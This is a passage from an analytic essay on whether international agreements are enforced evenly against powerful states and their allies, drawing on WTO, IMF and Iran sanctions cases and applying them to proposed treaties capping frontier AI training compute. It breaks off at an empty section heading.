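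Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, won a case over American restrictions on online gambling. It asked for permission to retaliate with measures worth $3.4 billion a year, but in 2007 arbitrators limited it to $21 million a year. Tariffs would have made imports more expensive for Antiguans without hurting the United States, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend its protection of American copyrights instead. More than a decade later, Antigua had not done so, and the United States had not settled the dispute.

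These cases involved different goods and laws, so the size of the complainant does not explain every difference between them. But the limit on retaliation itself favours large complainants. If an illegal barrier costs a large exporter $2 billion and a small one $20 million, the large exporter is allowed to inflict a hundred times as much damage in return, although the violator broke the same rule. Some small states may not bring a case at all, so their losses will not appear in the record of disputes.

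#### The blocked appeals body

The WTO's Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. Every government must agree to new appointments. The United States began blocking them in 2017, and by December 2019 too few members remained to hear appeals. American officials complained that the body missed its deadlines and created obligations that governments had never accepted.

A losing government can now appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case, and so prevent other members from adopting the ruling. The United States did this in January 2023 after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs. Indonesia had done the same a month earlier, after the EU won a case against it over nickel exports. Weak states can therefore block rulings this way as well as strong ones, though only a government willing to obstruct every appointment to the Appellate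 Body could have made this possible.

The EU, China and other WTO members have set up an alternative appeals procedure among themselves, but the United States has not joined. This makes an American violation harder to punish than one by a state that has joined.

### When the United States accepts enforcement

The American decision to accept the WTO's rules and later obstruct them fits an argument by Hovi and Skodvin (2017), in *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties*. They propose that the United States supports enforcement when it expects the benefits from changes in other countries' behaviour to exceed the costs of changing its own. They examined five treaties and interviewed 14 officials and experts. Their predictions depend on how much enforcement is likely to affect each side:

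| | Other countries change a lot | Other countries change little |
|---|---|---|
| United States changes a lot | Moderate support or opposition | Strong opposition |
| United States changes little | Strong support | Indifference |

The United States had already adopted rules similar to those in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, so it proposed trade restrictions to make other countries follow. It also supported strict enforcement when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. American officials expected that if their country ratified the treaty, domestic courts would make it comply even without strict international enforcement. The United States did not ratify it.

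The United States accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention even though it might miss the deadline for destroying its weapons. It could not stop other members from suspending its privileges or recommending voluntary sanctions, but it could veto mandatory sanctions or military action in the Security Council. It stayed out of the International Criminal Court, where it had no such veto and its worldwide military operations exposed it to prosecution.

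American officials expected to win more than they lost at the WTO because they thought other countries broke trade rules more often than the United States did. Hovi and Skodvin suggested in 2017 that growing protectionism might change this expectation. The American campaign against the Appellate Body began in earnest that year, which supports their argument, although the United States had complained about the body before.

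Bromund (2018), in *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement*, objects that all five treaties date from the end of the Cold War or the 1990s, when the United States was unusually powerful and unusually willing to consider such arrangements. He also distinguishes ruling on violations from punishing them. The WTO decides who broke the rules but leaves retaliation to the complainant, and the chemical weapons treaty leaves serious penalties to its members or the Security Council. On his account, the United States can accept judgments because it does not expect many states to act on them together.

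Bromund's distinction improves the theory because a powerful state has more reason to accept an automatic finding if weak victims must carry out the penalty themselves. Neither account directly measures leniency towards friends, but both suggest that automatic penalties will be most common where powerful states expect to escape them.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

Russia and China, which normally defend their vetoes, accepted an automatic penalty in 2015 that they could not veto. It could fall only on Iran. Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed that year's nuclear agreement and lifted the sanctions in six earlier resolutions, but it included a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring them:

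1. A participant in the agreement notifies the Council of "significant non-performance".
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If it does not, the earlier sanctions apply again.

The snapback rule for UN sanctions on Iran reversed the usual effect of the veto. Iran's supporters needed nine votes and no veto to keep the sanctions lifted, so a single permanent member could bring them back.

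In August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to use the snapback clause in Security Council Resolution 2231 to restore UN sanctions on Iran. It claimed the right to do so because the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, including Britain and France, disagreed, and the Council took no action. Although no member could veto the return of sanctions, the penalty still depended on members agreeing about who had the right to trigger it.

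Britain, France and Germany had a stronger claim, because they had stayed in the agreement. They notified the Council on 28 August 2025, citing Iran's large stock of highly enriched uranium. On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

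Russia and China refused to recognise the return of sanctions. They argued that the Europeans had skipped the agreement's own dispute procedure and had themselves broken promises to Iran. The second objection had some basis, since the Europeans had kept some restrictions on Iran that they were supposed to lift in October 2023. But Resolution 2231 did not require the Council to agree with a complaint of non-compliance before the sanctions returned.

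The clause stopped states friendly to Iran from vetoing the penalty. They could still refuse to carry it out, and their veto in September 2026 ended the work of the experts who would have reported on such refusals. The EU and Britain restored their own sanctions, so Iran lost much more access to Western markets than to Russian or Chinese ones.

The clause would not have ensured that the agreement was enforced equally, even if everyone had obeyed it. The United States faced no UN penalty when it abandoned the agreement while Iran was complying, and Iran's main remedy was to stop keeping its own promises.

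### How long a penalty lasts

The International Monetary Fund's (IMF's) loans to governments show that friends can benefit even after a penalty has begun. The IMF pays in instalments and sets conditions, such as a limit on government borrowing. If the borrower misses an important target, payments stop unless the IMF's executive board grants a waiver. They resume when the board approves the borrower's progress or new commitments. The United States has about a sixth of the votes, too few to approve a loan by itself.

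In *Lending Credibility* (2002), a study of post-communist countries during the 1990s, the political scientist Randall Stone found strong signs of American influence on the IMF. The IMF suspended loans to borrowers that mattered to the United States, as measured by American aid, but it restored their payments sooner than other borrowers'. In 2004, Stone reported a similar pattern in Africa, where ties to France and Britain also helped borrowers.

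Stone argues that short suspensions weaken enforcement even before a violation. A government that expects one has less to fear from missing a target, so it may miss more of them. Suppose the IMF suspends one country's loan three times for two months each and another country's once for nine months. A researcher who counted suspensions would think the IMF was stricter with the first country, even though that country went without money for six months rather than nine.

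A favoured borrower might also return to the programme sooner because it corrected its policies faster. Stone accounted for economic conditions, which makes this less likely, but a researcher cannot observe every promise a government makes in private. It is also hard to tell whether a borrower is favoured for its friendship or its importance. In 1996 the IMF approved a loan of about $10 billion to Russia shortly before an election. Western governments wanted Boris Yeltsin to defeat a communist in that election, but they also feared what might happen if a nuclear-armed state collapsed.

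### Where discretion moves

| System | What the rule made automatic | Where governments kept discretion |
|---|---|---|
| EU deficit rules after 2011 | The fine, once the Commission recommended it | Finding the violation and recommending the fine |
| WTO | Rulings and permission to retaliate | Carrying out retaliation, and later appointing appeal judges |
| UN sanctions on Iran | The return of sanctions | Carrying them out and monitoring them |
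| IMF loans | The suspension of payments | Granting waivers and ending the suspension |

Making one step of enforcement automatic can increase the number of penalties without making them more even. Suppose officials find 80% of violations, whoever commits them. They decide to punish 50% of a rival's detected violations but only 20% of a friend's, and states carry out 90% of the penalties. The rival is then penalised for 36% of its violations (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9), and the friend for about 14%. If the decision to punish becomes automatic, both figures rise to 72%. But if officials respond by finding only 30% of the friend's violations, its figure falls to 27%. The friend is still penalised more often than before, but the rival is now about 2.7 times as likely to be penalised for a violation, compared with 2.5 times under the old system.

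When the decision to penalise is automatic, favouritism can still affect how violations are found and how penalties are carried out, and it is harder to detect in the finding. Russia and China had to reject the sanctions on Iran openly, so other governments could see and criticise what they did. But an official can call a friend's violation minor or avoid the word "non-compliance", as the atomic agency's board did with South Korea. An automatic decision is therefore most useful when the body that finds violations does not depend on the violator's friends. Such a body would still be needed even if hardware that could stop AI training carried out the penalty itself.

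## What proposed agreements on frontier AI training say about violators

Some proposals for limiting frontier AI training rely on hardware of this kind, but no binding international limit on training appears to exist as of early December 2026. Governments have so far discussed general principles, military uses of AI and channels for talks.

### The diplomatic position

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails he wants them to accept. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham hopes the G20 group of large economies will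 agree on a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. None of the four guardrails caps training or sets a penalty for breaking the compact.

Burnham cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute thought AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it was highly uncertain, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

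The United States and China have agreed on less. In September they decided to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), with a November deadline for its first meeting (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. This understanding did not appear in any written statement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Without a text or a way to check compliance, either side would find it hard to prove that the other had violated the agreement.

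Competition between the two countries continues. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips four days before Bessent described the understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump also rejects international limits. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Some American politicians disagree, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who has called for a pause in advanced AI development.

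### Why governments could limit training

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, and they measure the total in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP each, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4, according to the *Summary* published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe.

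Anyone can copy software, but very few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. Inspectors could therefore record new chips at the factory and follow them to declared data centres. There, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun parts of the declared work to check that nobody was training a prohibited model.

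Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It traced only 15% of the total to specific facilities, though it looked only for large facilities.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains an unusually detailed draft. Under Articles II and IV, members would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of what was used to train GPT-4, and monitor training above 10²² FLOP. They would also have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility.

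Article I obliges each member to prevent prohibited development on its own territory. The duty to support other members' enforcement is much weaker. Each member "assists, or does not impede" reasonable measures by other members to stop development in non-member states, so a government could comply by doing nothing. This clause does not apply when the violator is a member.

#### Finding a violation

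An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips and monitor their use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written approval before any training run above 10²² FLOP could start.

Under Article X, any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site. If the council agreed, the country concerned would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China would both have to agree. This would make it hard to get permission to train a large model, and would also let either country block an inspection of its own territory or an ally's.

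Blocking an inspection would not hide all the evidence. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. Ordinary members would have no right to all of that information. They could use their own intelligence services, but many would depend heavily on what the two countries chose to share.

#### Disputes and penalties

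A member that suspects a violation can demand an explanation under Article XI. The accused state must acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and answer within five days. If this does not settle the matter, the complainant can take it to the council.

After finding a violation, the council "can" require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the stronger measures in Article XII, but it does not have to. The articles on the council and disputes do not exclude a council member from deciding its own case. If a finding needs consensus, as the rule on council decisions suggests, the United States and China could each prevent a finding against itself. Lord Derby's reading of the Luxembourg guarantee had much the same effect.

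#### Sanctions and force

Article XII lets members avoid this veto by acting without the council's approval. If there is credible evidence that a state is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, any member "may" take necessary and proportionate "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

Except in an emergency, a member state must try other approaches, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, before taking stronger action against a violator. It must publicly explain which activities it is targeting and under what conditions it would stop. It may not use the violation as a pretext for conquest or regime change. Other members, including the target if it is a member, promise not to retaliate for a measured action.

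On paper, Article XII treats every violator alike, including the United States, China and states outside the agreement. Article II presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, which makes it harder to dismiss an ally's violation as minor. But this presumption could also make a small breach of a numerical limit grounds for an attack.

The council would review each Protective Action afterwards and could treat an unjustified one as a violation. That decision would also require consensus, so the United States or China, unlike an ordinary member, could use its seat on the council to block a finding that its own attack on a data centre had gone too far.

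The legal basis for using force is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and argue that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and many governments reject a broad right to strike before one happens. Members of an agreement could promise not to retaliate against each other, but they could not remove a non-member's rights under the Charter. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but the legality of those strikes is disputed.

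#### Non-members and states that leave

Non-members would face restrictions even if they had no plans to build superintelligence. Article I denies them AI chips and factories that could contribute to building it without supervision. Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most AI chips but might not be able to join as a state. The draft suggests Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

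A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Article XII would still apply to it afterwards, so a violator could not escape enforcement just by leaving, though the agreement would not oblige anyone to act against it.

### Other ways to decide and enforce

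#### A larger council

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a related draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority can approve an inspection or find a violation, so the United States and China each have one vote and no veto. The lack of a veto is the most important difference for even enforcement, because a great power would need other states' support to protect itself or a friendly state.

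The accused state would still have some influence, since it would have to approve the inspectors, as under the two-state council. Article XII is also nearly identical, so each government would be free to do nothing even after a unanimous finding.

#### The 2023 compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposed a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. States would report large concentrations of chips and plan how to stop dangerous training quickly. Each state would have to take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty, but this requirement does not specify a penalty.

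Under Miotti's proposed treaty, states would report to the UN Security Council any people or groups suspected of building highly dangerous AI, and would negotiate later about an agency to verify compliance. The treaty would give no country special rights. But if enforcement depended on a binding Security Council resolution, any of the five permanent members could veto it.

#### Deterrence by sabotage

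In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of restraint that does not need a treaty. They expect that if one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, then attack power supplies or data centres if these failed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear attacks.

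Each government would decide for itself when a project had become too dangerous. This avoids the council's veto, but governments would not be promising to treat an ally's project like a rival's. The threat of sabotage comes from states that fear being dominated, and they may not fear an ally in the same way. Article XII would permit similar sabotage, but would tie it to an agreed limit and require a public explanation.

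#### Hardware guarantees and shared keys

In *Part III* of a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine AI chips with a built-in "guarantee processor" that could confirm what the chip had done and restrict what it could do next. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect the processor.

Rivals would have to trust the device's design. One option is for two hostile blocs to each supply one processor for the device, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Neither bloc could then defeat the check just by hiding a flaw in its own processor. States outside both blocs could also trust the device, as long as the blocs did not collude.

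Inspectors would also have to watch production. If a manufacturer slipped 1,000 compromised chips into the supply and inspectors closely examined a random one in every 1,000 chips, they would have about a 63% chance of examining at least one compromised chip. Hardware controls reduce the need for political decisions, but states would still have to look for older chips without them, and Aarne and Petrie assume that states would deter tampering by threatening to retaliate.

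A stronger version would let governments switch off one another's chips. Scher and colleagues mention two ways to do this, though their draft requires neither. The United States and China could install shut-off switches in each other's data centres, or chips could need regular approval from several states to keep working. Unlike a switch, the approval requirement would not depend on someone acting to stop a violator, because the chips would stop unless enough states renewed their approval.

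Whom a licence protects would depend on how many approvals its renewal requires. Suppose five states hold the keys. If all five must approve, one hostile state can shut down the chips of a country that has obeyed every rule. Requiring only three approvals would prevent that, but it would also let three friendly states keep a violator's chips running.

#### Relying on reputation

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that NATO members and China have signed a training limit but cannot shut down one another's AI development. He expects great powers to face only minor material penalties for a violation, so their main reason to comply is to protect their reputations. His assumption is deliberately pessimistic, and he hopes states will build hardware that allows stronger enforcement.

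His main subject is how an agreement should end. He recommends an initial period of five years and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a third of the notice required in the institute's draft. Four months is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken, so signatories could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that was catching up. But a short notice period gives the other signatories less time to respond to a state that wants to leave and resume training.

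### Who detects, who decides and who acts

| Proposal | Who detects a violation | Who decides that it happened | Who acts | Is anyone obliged to punish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body, members' intelligence services, whistleblowers | The United States and China together, or each member for itself under Article XII | Council or any member | No |
| If Anyone Builds It | International agency, members' intelligence services, whistleblowers | Majority of a 15-seat council, or each member for itself under Article XII | Council or any member | No |
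| Miotti | Each state, and later an agency | Unspecified, but states report suspects to the Security Council | Each state | Yes, but with no specified penalty |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Rivals' intelligence services | Each rival for itself | Rivals | No |
| Shared shut-off keys | Inspectors and the chips | Key holders | Key holders | Depends on the licence rules |
| Finke | Unspecified | Unspecified | Other states, mainly by trusting the violator less | No |

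### Where detection fails first

All of these arrangements depend on someone finding the violation. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the technical work into three tasks: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden chips. They think that if dangerous training came to need less computing power, finding hidden chips would become too difficult first. States could still manage the other two tasks even if it needed much less, because inspectors can shut down a data centre they know about and governments can stop production at the few factories that make the chips.

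A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. A facility with 1,000 has cooling units that look like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

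How much this matters depends on where governments set the cap. The table gives estimates of how long facilities of different sizes would take to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in the institute's draft and the 10²⁷ FLOP cap in two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list. The estimates assume that each H100 runs at half its maximum speed of 989 trillion operations a second.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Visibility if nobody hides the facility |
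|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | 8 months | 640 years | No distinctive outward sign |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 64 years | Hard to tell from other buildings |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 6 years | Mostly detectable |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 8 months | Detectable |

A violator could therefore break the lower cap within a month using a facility that satellites would probably miss. Breaking the higher cap within a year would take tens of thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide. The higher cap is easier to enforce, but it permits training runs a thousand times as large.

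Concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that this requirement falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a task that needs 10,000 chips would need about 1,000 roughly two years later. Their draft therefore restricts research on training methods as well as the use of chips.

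Koopmanschap and Barten's breaking point concerns only whether inspectors can find a violation. They do not examine how governments should respond to one, or what response would deter others.

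## Whether signatories would enforce an AI agreement against anyone who defects

If inspectors find a secret training run, other governments have to decide how to respond. Writers on AI agreements have paid much more attention to finding violations than to this decision. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance but does not cover enforcement. No government has yet had to enforce a limit on training, so the best evidence is how states have treated violators of other agreements. The main reason to expect signatories of an AI agreement to act differently is that they might all fear the same catastrophe.

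### The argument from a common danger

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a government that understood this would have no reason to rush ahead and would want to enforce a ban out of fear for its own survival. By this reasoning, an ally's training run is as dangerous as a rival's, because neither country could control the result.

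They accept that a state might gamble if it thought AI had a 95% chance of bringing it great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, though they consider those odds far too optimistic. But they argue that even a leader who believed those odds would probably hold back if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all made clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives. They think force may be necessary, and cite the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, though Iran was a rival of the United States rather than an ally.

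Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, admits that leaders might be unwilling to commit themselves to military action. But he suggests that leaders who were worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the restraint on others. This is a good point, because the signatories would be governments that had already given up something valuable out of fear.

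The argument that signatories would enforce an AI agreement against any defector is strongest when they sign it. Finke expects a signatory's assessment of AI to change faster than its views on most other policies, and a new government may not share the fears of the one that signed. Governments may also join for different reasons. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would help with mass unemployment, misuse of AI and geopolitical instability, so a state could support it without worrying that AI will escape human control. This makes an agreement easier to reach but harder to enforce, because a government that joined to protect jobs has little reason to risk an alliance by punishing an ally for one secret training run.

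### Why an ally's violation might still look less dangerous

Governments may estimate the danger of a training run differently depending on who conducts it. An American official might think a British laboratory has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a Chinese laboratory doing the same work has a 10% chance. The official could be sincere, and might be right about the laboratories' safety practices, but other signatories would find it hard to distinguish this judgement from favouritism.

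A government can also see an ally's progress as a benefit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a frontier AI project that the United States would run with its allies while still keeping China from the cutting edge. The project is not a plan for cheating, since its members could accept inspections to reassure outsiders. But a government that wants its alliance to stay ahead of China may see an ally's illegal progress as adding to that lead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times.

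Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of two rival blocs that can be extended to allies. In the model, the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing the race or a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a bloc gains by defecting first only if its chance of winning is above 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. They think fast detection could keep the chance below that, though the threshold is sensitive to the value of winning and falls to about 56% if winning is worth 2.

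Suppose that an ally defects and will succeed unless there is a catastrophe. Its success is worth 0.8 to another signatory, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement, because the ally will share the technology and is no military threat. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the signatory can expect 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and so loses only 0.28. It would lose 1 if a rival succeeded. The loss from the ally's defection rises to 0.6 at a 50% chance of catastrophe and 0.92 at 90%. The 0.8 is invented, but the pattern does not depend on it. Leaders would see an ally's defection as about as bad as a rival's only if they thought a catastrophe was very likely.

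#### Doubtful evidence and too little time

Data centres use the same chips to train new models and to run existing ones, so a violator can claim that it was only running existing models. Aarne and Petrie also describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government reports chips as lost after moving them to a secret site. Other governments are likely to accept such explanations from a friendly state.

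They may also have little time to decide. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that mutual restraint works only if each country can respond in time when the other secretly advances. It considers a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. The world's computing power keeps growing, so a cheater would need less and less time to pass the frozen frontier. If a prohibited project would take eight months at the start of the pause, and the computing power a cheater could divert doubled every year, the project would take about a week by the end of the fifth year.

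Slow enforcement would favour allies, because governments usually begin with private talks when an ally breaks the rules. South Korea suspended its nuclear weapons programme only after more than a year of American pressure. If persuading an ally to stop a training run took a year, the run would probably finish first.

Stopping the ally after that would be much harder. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, roughly what fits on an ordinary hard drive. Inspectors can watch an ally dismantle a reprocessing plant, but nobody knows how to prove that all copies of a model have been deleted, so they would have to take the ally's word for it.

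#### When the penalty is to abandon the agreement

The easiest way for a signatory to punish a violator would be to resume its own AI training. Aarne and Petrie expect this threat to help hold an agreement together, but carrying it out would restart the race the signatories wanted to avoid. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

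A signatory's threat to start racing if another defects is much more credible when the defector is a rival. A signatory that expects a rival to dominate it has good reason to race. If the defector is an ally, the signatory may prefer to do nothing or to ask for a share of the results.

### The enforcement calculation with a possible catastrophe

In the enforcement calculation, a government punishes a violation if pB + R > C. A possible catastrophe raises B, the benefit of getting the violator to comply. Let

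B = r + 50q

where r is the ordinary stake, such as a change in military power, and q is the chance, in the government's opinion, that the training run will end in catastrophe. Avoiding a certain catastrophe is therefore worth 50. As before, all the values are invented.

For an ally, suppose r is 2, p is 0.6, R is 0.5 and C is 3. The government punishes the ally if 0.6 × (2 + 50q) + 0.5 is more than 3, which happens when q is above about 4.3%. Even the 5% risk in Yudkowsky and Soares's example would be enough.

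For a nuclear-armed rival, let r be 10, p 0.2, R 0.5 and C 40. If the government is certain that the run will end in catastrophe, B is 60 and the left side of the formula is 12.5, far below 40. With these numbers, a shared fear of catastrophe can overcome a government's reluctance to enforce the agreement against a friend, but not its reluctance to enforce it against a powerful state.

The result depends heavily on the numbers, as the table shows. R is 0.5 in every row.

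| Violator | p | r | Value of avoiding catastrophe | C | Government punishes if q is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ally | 0.6 | 2 | 50 | 3 | 4.3% |
| Ally whose success would help the government | 0.6 | −5 | 50 | 3 | 18% |
| Ally that can manage without the government's help | 0.2 | 2 | 50 | 3 | 21% |
| Ally that supplies vital equipment | 0.6 | 2 | 50 | 10 | 28% |
| Ally that can manage without help and supplies vital equipment | 0.2 | 2 | 50 | 10 | 91% |
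| Nuclear-armed rival | 0.2 | 10 | 50 | 40 | Never |
| Nuclear-armed rival, catastrophe ten times as bad | 0.2 | 10 | 500 | 40 | 38% |
| Nuclear-armed rival, milder penalty | 0.2 | 10 | 50 | 8 | 55% |

The conclusion about allies is fragile. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% would punish the ally in the first row but not those in the other four. Those four cases are plausible, since several American allies make equipment that nobody else can supply.

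The conclusion about great powers is also sensitive to the assumed numbers. Setting C at 40 makes punishment four fifths as bad as the catastrophe, which is reasonable for an attack likely to start a nuclear war but not for sanctions or covert sabotage. A milder penalty could be worthwhile, as the last row shows, but only if it worked as well. If it had a 5% chance of success instead of 20%, the government would never use it.

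Yudkowsky and Soares would also object that 50 is much too low a value for human extinction. If avoiding catastrophe were worth more than 187.5, a government certain of the danger would accept a loss of 40 to punish the great power. The calculation shows that leaders would have to be fairly confident that the catastrophe was coming and consider it several times worse than the war they were risking, but it does not prove that strength always protects a violator.

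Doubtful evidence can also make the same government treat an ally and a rival differently. Suppose it thinks a run would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe but is only 40% sure that the run exists. For the ally in the first row, B falls from 7 to 2.8, and the left side of the formula falls from 4.7 to about 2.2, which is below the cost of 3, so the government waits for better evidence. For a weaker rival with r = 10, p = 0.2 and C = 1, the left side is 1.7, which is above the cost, so the government punishes the rival on the same evidence.

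### Four possible defectors

A government's response would also depend on what it can withhold from the violator. The four cases below assume that the United States and China have both signed an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose.

#### An American ally

The United States would be best placed to stop an ally from defecting. It could block sales of American-designed chips, cut off remote access to American data centres, or put the ally's military protection in doubt. It is already organising its partners to protect the supply of AI technology. In November 2026 it signed a declaration with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates to work together against theft and smuggling, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The declaration is meant to protect these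 countries' technology from others, so it doesn't show that they would cut off another signatory.

American policy on nuclear weapons suggests that Washington would press a dependent ally hard and in private, but might settle for less than full compliance if it needed the ally's help, as it did with Israel and Pakistan. It might, for example, let the ally keep a prohibited model in return for a promise not to release or announce it. This would be a poor compromise, since the ally could secretly use the model to develop a better one.

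Fear of losing China's cooperation could do more than fear of AI to stop the United States from favouring its ally. American and Chinese inspectors would work side by side, so China would probably learn of the violation, and might suspect that the ally was training the model on Washington's behalf. If Washington did nothing, China would have a good reason to leave the agreement. This raises R in the calculation, and an R above 1.8 is again enough for the United States to punish the ally, even if it sees no risk of catastrophe.

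By the same reasoning, American suspicion should make China stricter with its own partners. Barnett imagines an agreement in which each power brings in its allies. But if each power also polices its own allies, the system depends on both continuing to value the agreement.

#### China

The United States would have strong reasons to respond to a Chinese violation, and several allies would probably help it restrict exports. But it has already used some of its best penalties. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that China was ordering few of them because it was building up its own chip industry. He thought China was probably many years behind. A threat to stop selling chips is weak if China expects to do without them. The United States might have to sell China more chips under an agreement so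 that it has something to withhold later.

The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine suggests that Western governments would impose heavy sanctions on China if it broke an AI agreement, but would avoid open war. Those sanctions would hurt Western economies much more than the sanctions on Russia did, because they trade far more with China than they did with Russia. The United States might also try covert sabotage. If that failed, it would probably resume its own AI training, since Finke puts its lead over China at only about seven months.

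Signatories could also punish China for something it did not do. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency system for reporting serious AI incidents, but VOA reported in mid-November that it was not yet working. Until it works, the two governments will have to rely largely on direct contact between senior officials to clear up a false alarm.

#### The United States

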